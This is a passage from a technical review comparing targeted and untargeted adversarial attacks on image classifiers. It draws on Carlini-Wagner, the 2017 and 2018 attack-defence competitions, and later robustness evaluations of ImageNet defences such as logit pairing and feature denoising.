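The success rate is 100% in every cell because the attack has no perturbation budget and counts as successful whenever the network gives the target label, however large the change. Carlini (2018) later wrote in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* that an unbounded attack should always have a 100% success rate, and that evaluations should measure the distance instead. The equal success rates therefore do not show that the three kinds of target are equally easy.

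The paper's own distances show that targeted attacks are not more powerful. A random target needed a perturbation 1.3 times as large as the best-case target on MNIST, about 1.9 times on CIFAR-10 and 3 times on ImageNet. For the worst-case target, the ratios were 1.9, 3 and 6.9. By distance, the untargeted goal is easier, which agrees with the paper's claim that it is less strict.

The exact ratios are less reliable. The CIFAR-10 network was only 80% accurate, and Carlini and Wagner mention removing misclassified images only for ImageNet. An image that the network already mislabels needs no change to reach its best-case target. If a fifth of the CIFAR-10 images were mislabeled, the best-case mean for the rest would be about 0.21 instead of 0.17.

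On ImageNet, the best and worst cases are the easiest and hardest of 100 randomly sampled targets. The sample may miss the easiest and hardest classes overall, so if the attack always found the closest adversarial example, sampling could make the gap between the two cases look smaller than it is, but not larger. The labels in the ImageNet results are also confusing, because the best case is labelled "untargeted" and the worst case "least likely", though the text describes picking the easiest and hardest of the sampled targets, not the class with the lowest probability.

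Imperfect search has the opposite effect and widens the gap. Rony and colleagues designed a faster L2 attack that drops the weight c. It shrinks the perturbation after each step that finds an adversarial image and otherwise enlarges it. On ImageNet, against the same kind of network, it needed a mean perturbation of 0.36 with no target, 0.84 for an average target and 1.22 for the hardest of 100 sampled targets. The last figure is little more than half of Carlini and Wagner's 2.22. The images and sampled classes differed, but such a large drop suggests that the older attack used larger perturbations than necessary on hard targets. The ratio of the hardest-target perturbation to the untargeted one falls from 6.9 to 3.4.

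The norm matters even more. On ImageNet, the L∞ attack needed a mean change of 0.004 in the easiest case and 0.01 in the hardest, about 2.5 times as much. The L0 attack had to alter 48 pixels in the easiest case and 5,200 in the hardest, more than 100 times as many. There is therefore no single measure of how much harder a targeted attack is, even for one network and one set of images.

The paper does contain some success rates below 100%, for weaker attacks that Carlini and Wagner reran for comparison. They tried the fast gradient sign method at many budgets and counted a failure only if no budget produced the required label:

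| Dataset | Best-case target | Random target | Worst-case target |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 42% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99% | 51% | 1% |
| ImageNet | 100% | 2% | 0% |

With this single-step attack on ImageNet, success falls from 100% to 2% when the attacker must reach a random target. The iterative version of the same method brings the ImageNet rates back to 100%, 99% and 98%. Most of the failures therefore came from taking a single step, which reduces success far more when the attack has a target. The single-step results alone would make targeted attacks look much weaker than untargeted ones.

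A short search has a similar effect on the Carlini-Wagner attack. When Rony and colleagues limited it to 100 steps with a fixed c, the untargeted version succeeded on 99.4% of MNIST images. The targeted version succeeded for 86.9% of all targets, but only 31.7% of the hardest ones. With the full search, all three rates were 100%.

### Defensive distillation

Carlini and Wagner cared about accuracy because weak attacks had made a defence look much better than it was. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) had proposed defensive distillation, which trains two networks of the same size in turn. Both use a softmax that divides the logits by a constant T, the temperature, before computing probabilities. The first network learns from ordinary labels, and the second learns from the first one's probabilities.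 After training, the second network runs with T set to 1. Papernot and colleagues reported that this cut the success rate of an attack on one network from 95% to less than 0.5%.

The defence worked by hiding the gradient. Training at T = 100 makes the logits about 100 times larger, so at T = 1 the softmax gives the predicted class a probability of almost exactly 1. The gradient of the probabilities becomes so small that it rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. Attacks that use this gradient to decide how to change the input, including DeepFool and the L-BFGS attack of 2013, then fail.

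The margin loss avoids the problem because it uses the logits directly. The Carlini and Wagner attacks reached every target on distilled networks in all three norms. Carlini and Wagner judged that distillation added almost no protection, and they wrote in the slides for their 2017 conference talk that "Robustness against weak attacks is useless". Distillation did increase the mean L2 perturbation for a random target from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10, but raising the temperature from 1 to 100 had no effect on the distance their L2 attack needed.

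Targeting does not explain why the defence broke, because the attack that Papernot and colleagues had used was also targeted. Their attack failed because it took its gradients from the softmax output. In their July 2016 paper, Carlini and Wagner had already repaired it by dividing the logits by T before the softmax and changing how the attack selects pixels. The repaired version hit its chosen target on 96.4% of MNIST images.

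## The 2017 competition and the claim that targeted attacks are much weaker

Carlini and Wagner had full access to the networks they attacked and set no limit on the size of the perturbation. Entrants in the 2017 contest had a fixed limit on perturbation size, a few seconds per image and no access to the classifiers they had to fool. Kurakin and colleagues called targeted attacks "much weaker" while explaining how they scored these entries.

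Teams submitted programs, and the organizers ran them against one another. The final round had 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences, which were classifiers meant to resist attack. For this round, the organizers collected 5,000 new photographs of ImageNet classes, labelled them with an existing classifier, checked the labels by hand and kept the images secret. Teams had a separate set of 1,000 images for development.

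Each attack program received images in batches of 100 and had 500 seconds per batch. The organizers drew the L∞ budget for each batch at random from 4, 8, 12 and 16 out of 255. Targeted attacks also received an assigned target class for each image. The programs could not inspect or query the defences, so attackers had to compute perturbations on other models and hope that they transferred to the defences.

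### The scores

An attack earned one point each time it fooled one defence on one image. Write a for the attack, d for a defence, and yₖ and tₖ for the true label and the target of image Iₖ. The two scores are:

untargeted score = (number of pairs d, k with d(a(Iₖ)) ≠ yₖ) / (number of defences × number of images)

targeted score = (number of pairs d, k with d(a(Iₖ, tₖ)) = tₖ) / (number of defences × number of images)

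Kurakin and colleagues also list the raw points. In both tracks, dividing an entry's points by its score gives 525,000, which is 5,000 images times 105 defences. (The organizers counted a defence only if it processed every image, which presumably ruled out the other two.) Because the divisor is the same, scores can be compared across the two tracks.

| Track | Best entry | Fifth-best entry | Organizers' best sample attack |
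|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 0.782 | 0.756 | 0.346 |
| Targeted | 0.402 | 0.348 | 0.200 |

The best untargeted attack scored 1.9 times as high as the best targeted one. The ratio for the sample attacks was 1.7, but the untargeted one was the single-step fast gradient sign method, while the targeted one took 20 steps.

Some of the untargeted points came from mistakes that the defences would have made without any attack. Kurakin and colleagues do not give the defences' accuracy on clean images, so any correction for this is rough. If the average defence mislabelled 10% of clean images and still mislabelled them under attack, the best untargeted entry would have fooled the defences on about 76% of the remaining images, still far above 40%.

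### What the "worst score" measures

After the contest, the organizers also computed each attack's worst score. For an untargeted attack, this is the error rate it caused in the defence that resisted it best. The winning entry had a worst score of 13.6%, and the second-place entry had 34.1%, the highest among the top five.

Kurakin and colleagues give no such column for targeted attacks. In the disputed sentence, they explain that these attacks' worst scores are "generally not useful because targeted attacks are much weaker than non-targeted", and they add that all of them were 0. So for every targeted attack, at least one defence never gave the requested label on any of the 5,000 images, though it was not necessarily the same defence each time.

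"Worst" here describes the defence, not the target class. Lindqvist later misread the claim and reported it as covering targeted attacks, "even worst-case ones". Each image in the contest came with a single target, and the organizers did not look for the hardest one. *On Success and Simplicity* (2020) tested transfer attacks with low-ranked target classes.

Kurakin and colleagues do not discuss how much an attack's worst score across about a hundred defences can show, but the scoring rule makes a worst score of zero likely. An attack that hit its target every time on 104 defences and never on the last would have a score of 0.99 and a worst score of 0. The last defence need not be good. If a faulty program gave every image the same meaningless label, every targeted attack would score zero against it and every untargeted attack would score 100%.

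An untargeted attack, by contrast, will almost never score zero, because a defence's ordinary mistakes count as successes for the attack. The organizers' single-step sample attack scored 1.7% at worst. *CAAD 2018* (Sharma, Le and Alzantot, 2018), a report on a repeat of the contest, found that the winning 2017 defence mislabelled 1.7% of the clean development images. The sample attack may therefore have caused no additional errors in the defence that resisted it best.

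This does not explain the 34.1%. Whichever defence limited the sample attack to 1.7% must have been accurate on clean images, since an attack seldom corrects a classifier's mistakes. The second-place entry fooled every defence, including that one, on at least 34.1% of the images. The worst scores are therefore evidence that the best untargeted attacks were harder to stop than the targeted ones, but we can't tell from the zeros by how much. The average scores are a better guide, and they differ by a factor of about two.

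### How one team won both tracks

A team from Tsinghua University called TSAIL won both attack tracks and the defence track. Dong and colleagues describe its attack in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*. It modifies the basic iterative method, which follows only the current gradient at each step. The new method keeps a running total g of past gradients and follows the sign of that instead:

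gₙ₊₁ = μ · gₙ + ∇J(x′ₙ, y) / |∇J(x′ₙ, y)|₁

x′ₙ₊₁ = x′ₙ + α · sign(gₙ₊₁)

Dividing each gradient by the sum of its absolute values stops steps with large gradients from dominating the total. The factor μ controls how quickly old gradients lose weight, and Dong and colleagues set it to 1, so old gradients keep their full weight. They argue that the plain method tends to settle in small regions of error specific to the model under attack, and that a steadier direction moves the image past them. When they attacked Inception v3 at ε = 16, three other normally trained networks misclassified 16% to 23% of the images made with the plain method and 36% to 49% of those made with momentum.

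The team also attacked several models at once by averaging their logits. Its untargeted entry used eight models and 10 steps. Targeted attacks did not transfer in the team's tests, so for that track it concentrated on a few public models that defenders were likely to use. It attacked two of them for 40 steps at the smallest budget and five for 20 steps at the larger budgets.

The winning targeted score of 0.402 therefore mostly reflects how well the team guessed which models the defenders would use. If the attack had hit every target on the defences built from those models and none on the rest, a score of 0.402 would mean about 42 defences out of 105. The real results were surely more mixed, because many defences altered the image before classifying it. But the score would have been much lower if more teams had trained their own models, and higher if more had submitted the public ones unchanged,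 so the factor of two between the tracks depends on what the defenders built.

Dong and colleagues' own experiments separate the two situations. They attacked six models together and tested the images on a seventh. All seven had classified the clean images correctly, so ordinary mistakes cannot inflate the results. On the six models under attack, the momentum method succeeded more than 99% of the time with either goal. On the seventh, the results were very different:

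| Type of held-out model | Untargeted, error rate | Targeted, target hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Normally trained (four models) | 81% to 90% | 17% to 22% |
| Adversarially trained (three models) | 56% to 67% | 1.6% to 2.0% |

These figures are for the L2 norm. In the L∞ norm, the targeted attack hit its target on less than 1% of images for each adversarially trained model. In both norms, the targeted attack had three times the budget of the untargeted one. The description "much weaker" is fair for targeted attacks made without access to the models, and perhaps an understatement when those models are adversarially trained. With access, the two goals were about equally achievable at these budgets.

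The notes accompanying dongyp13's winning code, *Targeted-Adversarial-Attack*, report "little transferability" in other teams' entries as well. According to Kurakin and colleagues, the third-place team in the targeted track found that targeted images made on one model lowered other models' accuracy but almost never produced the target label.

Sangxia Huang, who came second in both tracks, randomly distorted the image at each step to make the untargeted attack transfer better. At ε = 16, the attack fooled a held-out Inception v4 on 92% of images and two held-out adversarially trained models on 58% and 63%. The same distortions severely reduced targeted success even on the models under attack, although those models usually still gave some wrong label. In *Kaggle NIPS Competitions 2017*, toshi-k describes a similar problem with smoothing the gradient across neighbouring pixels. Heavy smoothing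 did not harm the untargeted entry, which came fifth, but sometimes weakened the targeted one, which came ninth.

### Why errors carry over and labels seldom do

Liu, Chen and colleagues had measured this difference before the contest, in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016). They recorded how often the second model gave the target label, which the 2016 experiments with the least-likely class had not done.

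They used five ImageNet networks and 100 photographs that all five classified correctly, and chose a target label for each photograph that was far in meaning from the true one. They then ran an iterative attack on one network and tested the resulting images on the other four. Untargeted images caused errors in 61% to 95% of attempts, depending on the pair of networks. Targeted images always produced the target label on the attacked network, but in only 0% to 4% of attempts on another network. A larger perturbation barely changed this rate.

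The perturbations had a root-mean-square size of about 23 brightness levels, whereas the contest allowed no pixel value to change by more than 16. Untargeted attacks also need large perturbations to fool other networks reliably. When Liu and colleagues kept the size below 2 levels, untargeted images still fooled the network they were designed to attack every time, but they fooled other networks in at most 16% of attempts.

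The shape of the region that each network assigns to the true label partly explains this. Liu and colleagues took a photograph of an anemone fish and mapped the labels that the five networks gave to images in a flat slice of image space around it. One axis was one network's gradient direction, and the other was random. The edges of the "anemone fish" region lined up closely across the networks, so a step that leaves the region in one network tends to leave it in the others. Far from the photograph, however, the networks disagreed about which wrong label to give.

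Across the whole slice, each network gave at most 21 of the 1,000 possible labels, so most targets could not be reached there at any distance. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is why single-step attacks, which can only move along one line, usually missed their targets even on the network they were computed for. One photograph is weak evidence for a general explanation, but the single-step method also had low targeted success in Carlini and Wagner's ImageNet tests.

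The three-class example from earlier shows how an attack can cause an error in a second model without producing the target label. Suppose an attack aimed at C moves the input to u = 0, v = 1.1, where C's logit is 1.1 and the true class's is 1. A second model has the same logits except for B's, which is 2u + 1.2v. It also classifies the origin correctly, but at the attacked point B's logit is 1.32, so it gives the label B, which counts as a success for an untargeted attack but not for one aimed at C.

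Networks give the same wrong label more often than chance would predict. Liu and colleagues made untargeted adversarial images on one network. When two networks both misclassified an image, they gave the same wrong label 13% to 40% of the time, depending on the pair. With 999 wrong labels available, random guessing would give about 0.1%. So a targeted attack has some shared structure to exploit, but nothing in an attack on a single network favors the shared part.

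Attacking several networks together supplies that reason. Liu and colleagues averaged the probabilities that four networks gave to the target, then searched for an image that made the average high:

loss = −log(α₁p₁(t) + α₂p₂(t) + α₃p₃(t) + α₄p₄(t))

Here pᵢ(t) is the probability that network i gives to the target, and the weights αᵢ were equal. On the fifth network, which the attack had not used, the target hit rate rose to between 11% and 46%. This was the first time that another ImageNet model had assigned the target label to a large share of targeted examples. The same change also helped untargeted attacks, which caused errors on 94% to 100% of images on the fifth network, with perturbations little more than half as large as the targeted ones.

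Liu and colleagues then submitted some of the same images to Clarifai.com, a commercial image-labelling service whose model, training data and list of labels they did not know. Of the targeted images made using four networks, 76% received labels unrelated to the true content, but only 18% received labels close to the target. For images made using a single network, the figures were 57% and 2%. The researchers judged the labels by eye, so these percentages are approximate. Both percentages in each pair describe the same set of images, so a difference in search method cannot explain the gap between 76% and 18%.

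Liu and colleagues' targeted results look better than TSAIL's in the contest, where averaging over several models produced no visible transfer. Liu and colleagues used 100 steps and perturbations of about 30 brightness levels, roughly twice the contest's maximum. They also tested only normally trained networks, while many of the contest's defences relied on adversarial training.

### The 2018 contest

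The contest ran again in 2018 as the Competition on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses, or CAAD. The organizers fixed the budget at 32 out of 255 and allowed only one second per image, though on a faster processor. GeekPwn (2018), the security contest that hosted it, announced the rankings without scores, so the official results cannot be used to check the ratio from 2017. One team again won both attack tracks.

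That team was Sharma and colleagues, and their report includes tests on the 1,000 development images. They ran TSAIL's momentum method at the new budget, with 7 steps for the untargeted version and 10 for the targeted one. The last column is for a targeted attack close to their final entry.

| Classifier | Untargeted momentum | Targeted momentum | Targeted, with smoothing and random resizing |
|---|---|---|---|
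| Inception v3 | 100% | 99.7% | 98.1% |
| Adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2 | 98.5% | 87.4% | 72.7% |
| NASNet | 92.9% | 0.12% | 45.9% |
| Winning 2017 defence | 69.9% | 0% | 62.0% |
| Second-placed 2017 defence | 71.5% | 0.05% | 58.4% |
| Defence that keeps two bits per pixel value | 60.4% | 0% | 0.15% |
| Defence that randomly drops pixels | 60.8% | 0% | 0.10% |

The attacks used the first two models directly, but none used NASNet, a newer network. On NASNet, the momentum method's success rate falls from 92.9% for untargeted attacks to almost zero for targeted ones.

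The last column shows that much of this weakness came from the search method. Sharma and colleagues randomly resized and padded the image before computing the gradient, then smoothed the gradient across neighbouring pixels, as toshi-k had done in 2017. The target hit rate on NASNet rose to 45.9% within the same 10 steps. They could not explain why smoothing worked so well. The result against the second-placed 2017 defence is less impressive than it looks, because that defence uses the same random resizing, so the attack was in effect tuned against it.

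These figures also show that the worst score can barely change even when the average rises substantially. Averaged over the seven classifiers, the targeted hit rate rose from 27% to 48%, while the minimum rose only from 0% to 0.10%. The two defences responsible for that minimum were inaccurate even on clean images, with error rates of 11% and 22%. Those mistakes would have counted in favour of an untargeted attack.

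For the untargeted track, Sharma and colleagues used a neural network trained in advance to turn any image into an adversarial one, a method that had come fourth in 2017. It scored between 98% and 100% on every classifier in the table except the one that drops pixels, where it scored 66.7%. Although the attack was untargeted, it mostly produced the same wrong label, "jigsaw puzzle", whatever the image showed. When they changed one of their defences to give its second choice whenever its first was "jigsaw puzzle", its accuracy under this attack rose from 23.8% to 42.0%.

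Some labels therefore carry over quite readily between models. Targeted attackers could not exploit this in either contest, because the organizers assigned the targets. An attacker who could choose "jigsaw puzzle" as the target for every image might have scored much closer to the untargeted entries.

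## Defences tested with a single chosen target, 2018 to 2023

The contest organizers assigned targets to compare attacks. From 2018, researchers who built defences for ImageNet also used assigned targets to measure how robust their own classifiers were. They picked one wrong class at random for each image, ran an attack towards it and reported the classifier's accuracy under attack. This test can badly overstate robustness, because it tries only one of the 999 wrong classes that an attacker could use.

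### Why ImageNet papers used random targets

The recommendation to use random targets came from *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018), a paper about breaking defences. It examined nine recent defences and found that seven worked by leaving the attacker without a usable gradient. It used untargeted attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, it gave each of 1,000 images a random target, because many ImageNet classes are so similar that an untargeted error can be trivial. Its example was a German shepherd labelled as a Doberman. Kurakin and colleagues had raised a similar concern about sled dogs in 2016.

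A random target suits a paper that attacks defences, because producing an arbitrary label on almost every image demonstrates more than just causing errors. But a defender wants to show that attacks fail, and attacks are more likely to fail when the target is random. Athalye and colleagues noted this, writing that "for a defender, the harder task is to argue robustness to untargeted attacks".

The problem gets worse as the number of classes grows. A random target has a one in nine chance of being the easiest wrong class on CIFAR-10, but only a one in 999 chance on ImageNet. If five other ImageNet classes closely resemble the true one, a random target will be one of them about 0.5% of the time.

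A targeted attack can miss a nearby error even when any wrong label counts as a success. In the earlier husky example, a step towards "airplane" lowers the logit for malamute, the nearest error, as well as the one for husky. If the attack can't reach "airplane" within the budget, the model can still predict husky at the end of the run, even though a short step towards malamute would have changed the label.

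### Adversarial logit pairing

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, proposed a defence that builds on adversarial training. For each training image x, the method makes an attacked copy x̃ and penalizes the network if the two produce different logits:

loss = J + λ · average of |f(x) − f(x̃)|²

Here J is the usual adversarial training loss, f gives the logits, and λ weights the penalty. The attacked copies came from projected gradient descent (PGD), the basic iterative method started from a random point within the budget.

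Kannan and colleagues assumed an attacker with full access to the network and an L∞ budget of 16/255. They ran eight kinds of attack, four aimed at a random class and four at the least-likely class, and reported the lowest accuracy under any of them. That was 27.9% for logit pairing, compared with 3.9% for their adversarial training without the penalty and 1.5% for the best earlier defence. They tested only with targeted attacks, citing the advice of Athalye and colleagues, and also used targeted attacks in training.

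The attacks ran for at most 10 steps, and each step moved a pixel by at most 2 brightness levels, so a pixel could move at most 20 levels in total. PGD can start a pixel at one edge of its allowed range, and from there the pixel could not reach the other edge, which is 32 levels away.

Four months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked the defence's released network. They kept the budget, the access and the random targets, but ran the attack for more steps. Raising the number of steps from 20 to 100 in the released evaluation code was enough to reduce accuracy significantly. They then wrote their own version of PGD and ran it for up to 1,000 steps.

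| Test | Goal | Steps | Accuracy | Target hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kannan and colleagues | Random or least-likely target | up to 10 | 27.9% | not reported |
| Engstrom and colleagues | Random target | up to 1,000 | 0.6% | 98.6% |
| Engstrom and colleagues | Untargeted | up to 1,000 | 0.1% | – |

Between the first two rows, the attack stays targeted but the search is longer, and accuracy falls by 27.3 points. Making the attack untargeted lowers accuracy by only another half a point, so the longer search seems to have broken this defence.

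The 27.3 points do not isolate the effect of the extra steps, because Kannan and colleagues told Engstrom and colleagues that the published figures for the defence came from other, unreleased models. The benchmark by Dong and colleagues gives this some support. It measured 49.0% accuracy on clean images for a public logit-pairing network, whereas Kannan and colleagues had reported about 72% for theirs. The test with 20 and 100 steps is better evidence because it used one network and one program, but Engstrom and colleagues gave no figures for it.

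They also plotted the defended network's loss around individual images and found that it was sometimes bumpier than an undefended network's. Gradient descent took more steps to find an adversarial image, but it still found one.

The goal made so little difference because the attack could reach almost every target. The same is true in the three-class example at a budget of 1.1, where even the worst-case target succeeds. When a defence has failed completely, testing a single random target gives roughly the right result if the search runs long enough. Neither paper reports an untargeted attack with 10 steps, so we can't tell how much the choice of goal contributed to the original 27.9%.

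Engstrom and colleagues objected to the goal of resisting only targeted attacks. They argued that a defence that does so is weaker than one that resists untargeted attacks. They also said that the advice to use random targets on ImageNet does not apply when the aim is to show that a defence is secure.

### Feature denoising and local linearization

The next prominent ImageNet defence was tested against a much longer attack, but still with one random target per image. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, noticed that small changes to an image produce a lot of noise in a network's intermediate layers. They added blocks to ResNet-152, a standard image classifier, to smooth these layers, and trained it on images attacked with 30 steps of PGD.

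At a budget of 16/255, the network's accuracy was 55.7% after 10 attack steps, 45.5% after 100 and 42.6% after 2,000. Xie and colleagues counted every misclassification as an error, even if the network did not predict the attack's target class. They found that the attack gained little between 1,000 and 2,000 steps. Unlike logit pairing, this defence did not collapse under a longer search, so 42.6% might have looked like a fair estimate of its robustness.

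Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, got a very different figure for the published network. Their own defence trains a network so that its loss changes almost linearly near each training image. It penalizes the largest gap, within the budget, between the true loss and a straight-line prediction:

γ = the maximum over δ of |loss(x + δ) − loss(x) − δ · ∇loss(x)|

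If γ is small, the gradient at the image predicts the effect of an attack well, so the loss surface is not jagged enough to keep an attack from finding errors.

To compare defences, Qin and colleagues ran an untargeted attack that raises the largest wrong logit relative to the true one. The attack took 200 steps from each of 20 random starting points, and a success from any of them counted. They also ran a random-target attack with the same number of steps and starts, but for that one they reported the target hit rate and not the accuracy. These are the results at 16/255, with the accuracy from Xie and colleagues' 2,000-step attack alongside:

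| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy, random target (Xie and colleagues) | Hit rate, random target (Qin and colleagues) | Accuracy, untargeted (Qin and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | 64.1% | 39.2% | 40.0% | 6.3% |
| Feature denoising | 66.8% | 42.6% | 38.0% | 7.5% |
| Local linearization | 51.2% | – | 43.8% | 6.1% |

The feature denoising network kept 42.6% accuracy in Xie and colleagues' targeted test and 7.5% in Qin and colleagues' untargeted test. The switch from a targeted to an untargeted attack does not explain all of that 35-point gap, because Qin and colleagues also used a different loss and 20 starting points, and they tested 1,000 images instead of 50,000.

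Qin and colleagues' own two attacks are a closer comparison. The untargeted attack left 92.5% of images with a wrong label, while the random-target attack produced the requested label on only 38.0%. About a third of the images were misclassified before any attack, which inflates the untargeted figure, but accuracy still fell by 59 points. The random-target attack's loss function may also have lowered its success rate. It compares the target only with the true class, so a run could fail because some other class scored highest.

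The contrast was starker when Qin and colleagues retrained the feature denoising network for a budget of 4/255. The untargeted attack cut its accuracy from 69.7% to 38.9%. The random-target attack succeeded on 0.4% of images, which on its own would suggest that the network was almost perfectly robust.

At that budget, a single random target also fails to separate good defences from worse ones. Local linearization kept 47.0% accuracy under the untargeted attack and plain adversarial training kept 39.7%, but their hit rates under the random-target attack were nearly equal, at 0.4% and 0.5%.

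The original worry about trivial errors still applies to these results, since neither paper reports how many untargeted errors were confusions between similar classes. But a random target is a crude way to exclude such errors. A tester could instead group similar classes and count only misclassifications outside the true class's group, which would still let the attacker choose among hundreds of labels.

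Qin and colleagues also suspect that a budget of 16/255 is too large for the changes to count as imperceptible. In one of their attacked images, the kerb beside a bobsled had disappeared and faint shapes had appeared on the white background. If they are right, the 7.5% comes from a harsh test of the defence, but the same objection applies to the 42.6%, which Xie and colleagues measured at the same budget.

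### The same attacks under both goals

Dong and colleagues designed *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* to remove most of these differences in method. They tested 16 classifiers, eight on CIFAR-10 and eight on ImageNet, including some defended with logit pairing or feature denoising. They ran nearly all of their attacks in both untargeted and targeted versions, with one random target per image for the targeted version.

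For attacks with a perturbation budget, the researchers searched for the smallest budget at which the attack reached its goal on each image. This gives an estimate of d(x) for the untargeted goal and d(x, t) for the targeted one. Plotting the share of images successfully attacked at each budget gives one curve per goal, and the horizontal distance between the curves is the extra perturbation that the target requires. The accuracy curves are easier to compare than the success rates because they use every image under both goals. The untargeted success rate for the logit-pairing network, for example, covers only about half of the 1,000 test images.

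Dong and colleagues published the targeted results only as curves, and none of their five main findings compares targeted with untargeted attacks. One of the findings is that which of two defences is more accurate can depend on the attack's budget or number of steps. On CIFAR-10, a defence called TRADES was more accurate than standard adversarial training at a budget of 0.05 but less accurate at 0.15. Since a targeted attack usually needs a larger budget to do the same damage, switching between targeted and untargeted attacks at a fixed budget could also change which defence looks better.

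The low figure from Qin and colleagues means that the random-target test had exaggerated how well feature denoising worked, not that the defence was useless. It still did better than the other seven ImageNet models under the untargeted white-box attacks.

In *Adversarial Attacks against Binary Similarity Systems*, Capozzi, D'Elia and colleagues (2023) measured both targeted and untargeted attacks on three neural networks that compare compiled functions, the small units that make up a program. Each network scores a pair of functions from 0 to 1, with high scores for functions that probably came from the same source code. Security analysts use such systems to find plagiarized or malicious code.

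The goal of the untargeted attack is to make a function look unlike its original, with a similarity score of 0.5 or less. The goal of the targeted attack is to make it look like one chosen other function, with a score of 0.8 or more. Both insert instructions into branches that the program never runs, so the function behaves as before. The main black-box attack adds one instruction at a time, usually the one that improves the score most, and stops at the threshold or after 60 instructions.

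| System | Success, targeted | Success, untargeted | Instructions inserted, targeted | Instructions inserted, untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 27.5% | 53.9% | 44 | 11 |
| GMN | 59.7% | 91.6% | 28 | 4 |
| SAFE | 60.7% | 90.6% | 25 | 8 |

The targeted attack needed roughly three to seven times as many instructions as the untargeted one and succeeded less often. The true difference in instructions is probably larger, because the averages exclude attacks that had not succeeded after 60 instructions.

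The choice of target also affected the success rate. The table uses random pairs of functions. When Capozzi and colleagues paired functions of similar length, targeted success rose to 83.4% against SAFE, not far below the untargeted rate, but fell somewhat against the other two systems.

In their white-box attack, neither goal consistently required fewer added instructions. With the largest number of added branches, the attack inserted about 39 instructions into successful examples against SAFE under either goal. Against GMN, it inserted 860 for the untargeted goal and 461 for the targeted one. The counts for SAFE were similar because the attack fills each added branch with a fixed number of instructions. The untargeted goal still had the higher success rate on all three systems. On SAFE, its rate was 87%, compared with 22% for the targeted goal.

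These results apply to image classifiers only by analogy, because the thresholds partly determine how hard each goal is. An altered function could also score 0.8 against its target and 0.6 against its original, which is a targeted success but an untargeted failure. This cannot happen with labels, because reaching any wrong target label is already an error.

### One target and every target

An untargeted attack on a classifier succeeds if it produces any wrong class, so a defence that resists one chosen target may still fail against it. Showing that the defence resists every target is enough to establish that it resists untargeted attacks.

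If an attack could reach 10 of the 999 wrong classes on every image, the true robust accuracy would be 0%. An exact search aimed at one random wrong class would succeed on only about 1% of images. Even if it tried 100 different random targets per image, it would still fail on about 35% of images.

The second half of the rule holds only if the searches are exact, and those in the first tests of logit pairing probably were not. Trying every target also takes a lot of computation. Qin and colleagues did not run that test on ImageNet because it could take several days even on 50 GPUs.

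## Targeted searches as tests of untargeted robustness, 2019 to 2026

Testing with one random target leaves almost every wrong class untried, but testing with many targets can find errors that an untargeted attack misses. Carlini and colleagues therefore advised running both kinds of attack, though they put this advice late in their 2019 checklist, among pitfalls they thought relevant to fewer evaluations. A year later, other researchers built the idea into what became the default test for comparing defences.

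As in the multi-target attacks described earlier, any wrong label counts as a success in these tests, so targeted runs can do better only where the untargeted search misses an adversarial example that exists.

### Following the runner-up

For example, a classifier might have two inputs, u and v, and three classes. The true class has a constant logit of 1, class B has logit 0.5 + 0.1u, and class C has logit 4v. The attack starts at u = v = 0, where the logits are 1, 0.5 and 0, and can change each input by up to 0.3.

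An untargeted attack with the margin loss raises the largest wrong logit relative to the true one. At the origin, B has the largest wrong logit, so the attack increases u and leaves v unchanged, because v doesn't affect B's logit. At u = 0.3, B's logit is only 0.53, and the attack fails. An attack that targets C increases v to 0.3, which raises C's logit to 1.2 and causes an error.

The untargeted attack would still fail with more steps, because the gradient with respect to v stays at zero along its whole path. Random starting points help because some of them make C the runner-up. This happens wherever 4v is greater than 0.5 + 0.1u, which covers about 29% of the points within the budget. From those points the attack increases v and succeeds, and from the others it increases u and fails. Five random starts therefore succeed about 82% of the time and two starts about 50%, while a pair of targeted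 runs, one for each wrong class, always succeeds.

The margin loss causes the failure here, since untargeted cross-entropy would also find C. The cross-entropy gradient weights every wrong logit by that class's probability, which at the origin is 31% for B and 19% for C. Because C's logit changes 40 times as fast as B's, the gradient is about 0.75 for v and only 0.03 for u. A sign step increases both coordinates to 0.3, and C's logit reaches 1.2. In the earlier example with an L2 budget of 0.52, cross-entropy failed instead, because it split one short step between two classes.

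### MultiTargeted

Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, turned this idea, which Carlini and Wagner's footnote had anticipated, into an attack called MultiTargeted. It works through the wrong classes in turn. For each class t, it picks a random starting point within the budget and takes PGD steps that increase the difference

z_t − z_y

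where z_t is the target's logit and z_y is the true class's. If there is enough computing time, it repeats this from several starting points per target. The loss ignores all the other classes.

Gowal and colleagues proved that MultiTargeted always finds the best attack under three conditions. The set of allowed inputs must be convex, meaning that a straight line between any two allowed inputs stays inside the set. L2 and L∞ budgets both give convex sets. The model must also be linear within that set, and each wrong class must get at least one run.

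In a linear model, each difference z_t − z_y is a linear function of the input, so gradient ascent on it over a convex set cannot get stuck at a local maximum that falls short of the global one. The margin loss is the largest of several such differences, so it has a valley wherever two of them cross. A run that starts on the wrong side of a valley climbs toward the wrong maximum, as the untargeted attack did when it followed B.

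To measure how often untargeted attacks miss errors, Gowal and colleagues generated a million random linear classifiers with one input value and three classes. Where an error was possible, untargeted PGD with two random starts found it 96.16% of the time, and MultiTargeted always did. When only one of the two wrong classes was within reach, the untargeted rate fell to 92.39%. With more classes, PGD also did worse when fewer of them were within reach. A good defence leaves few classes within reach, so an untargeted margin attack is most likely to miss errors on well-defended models.

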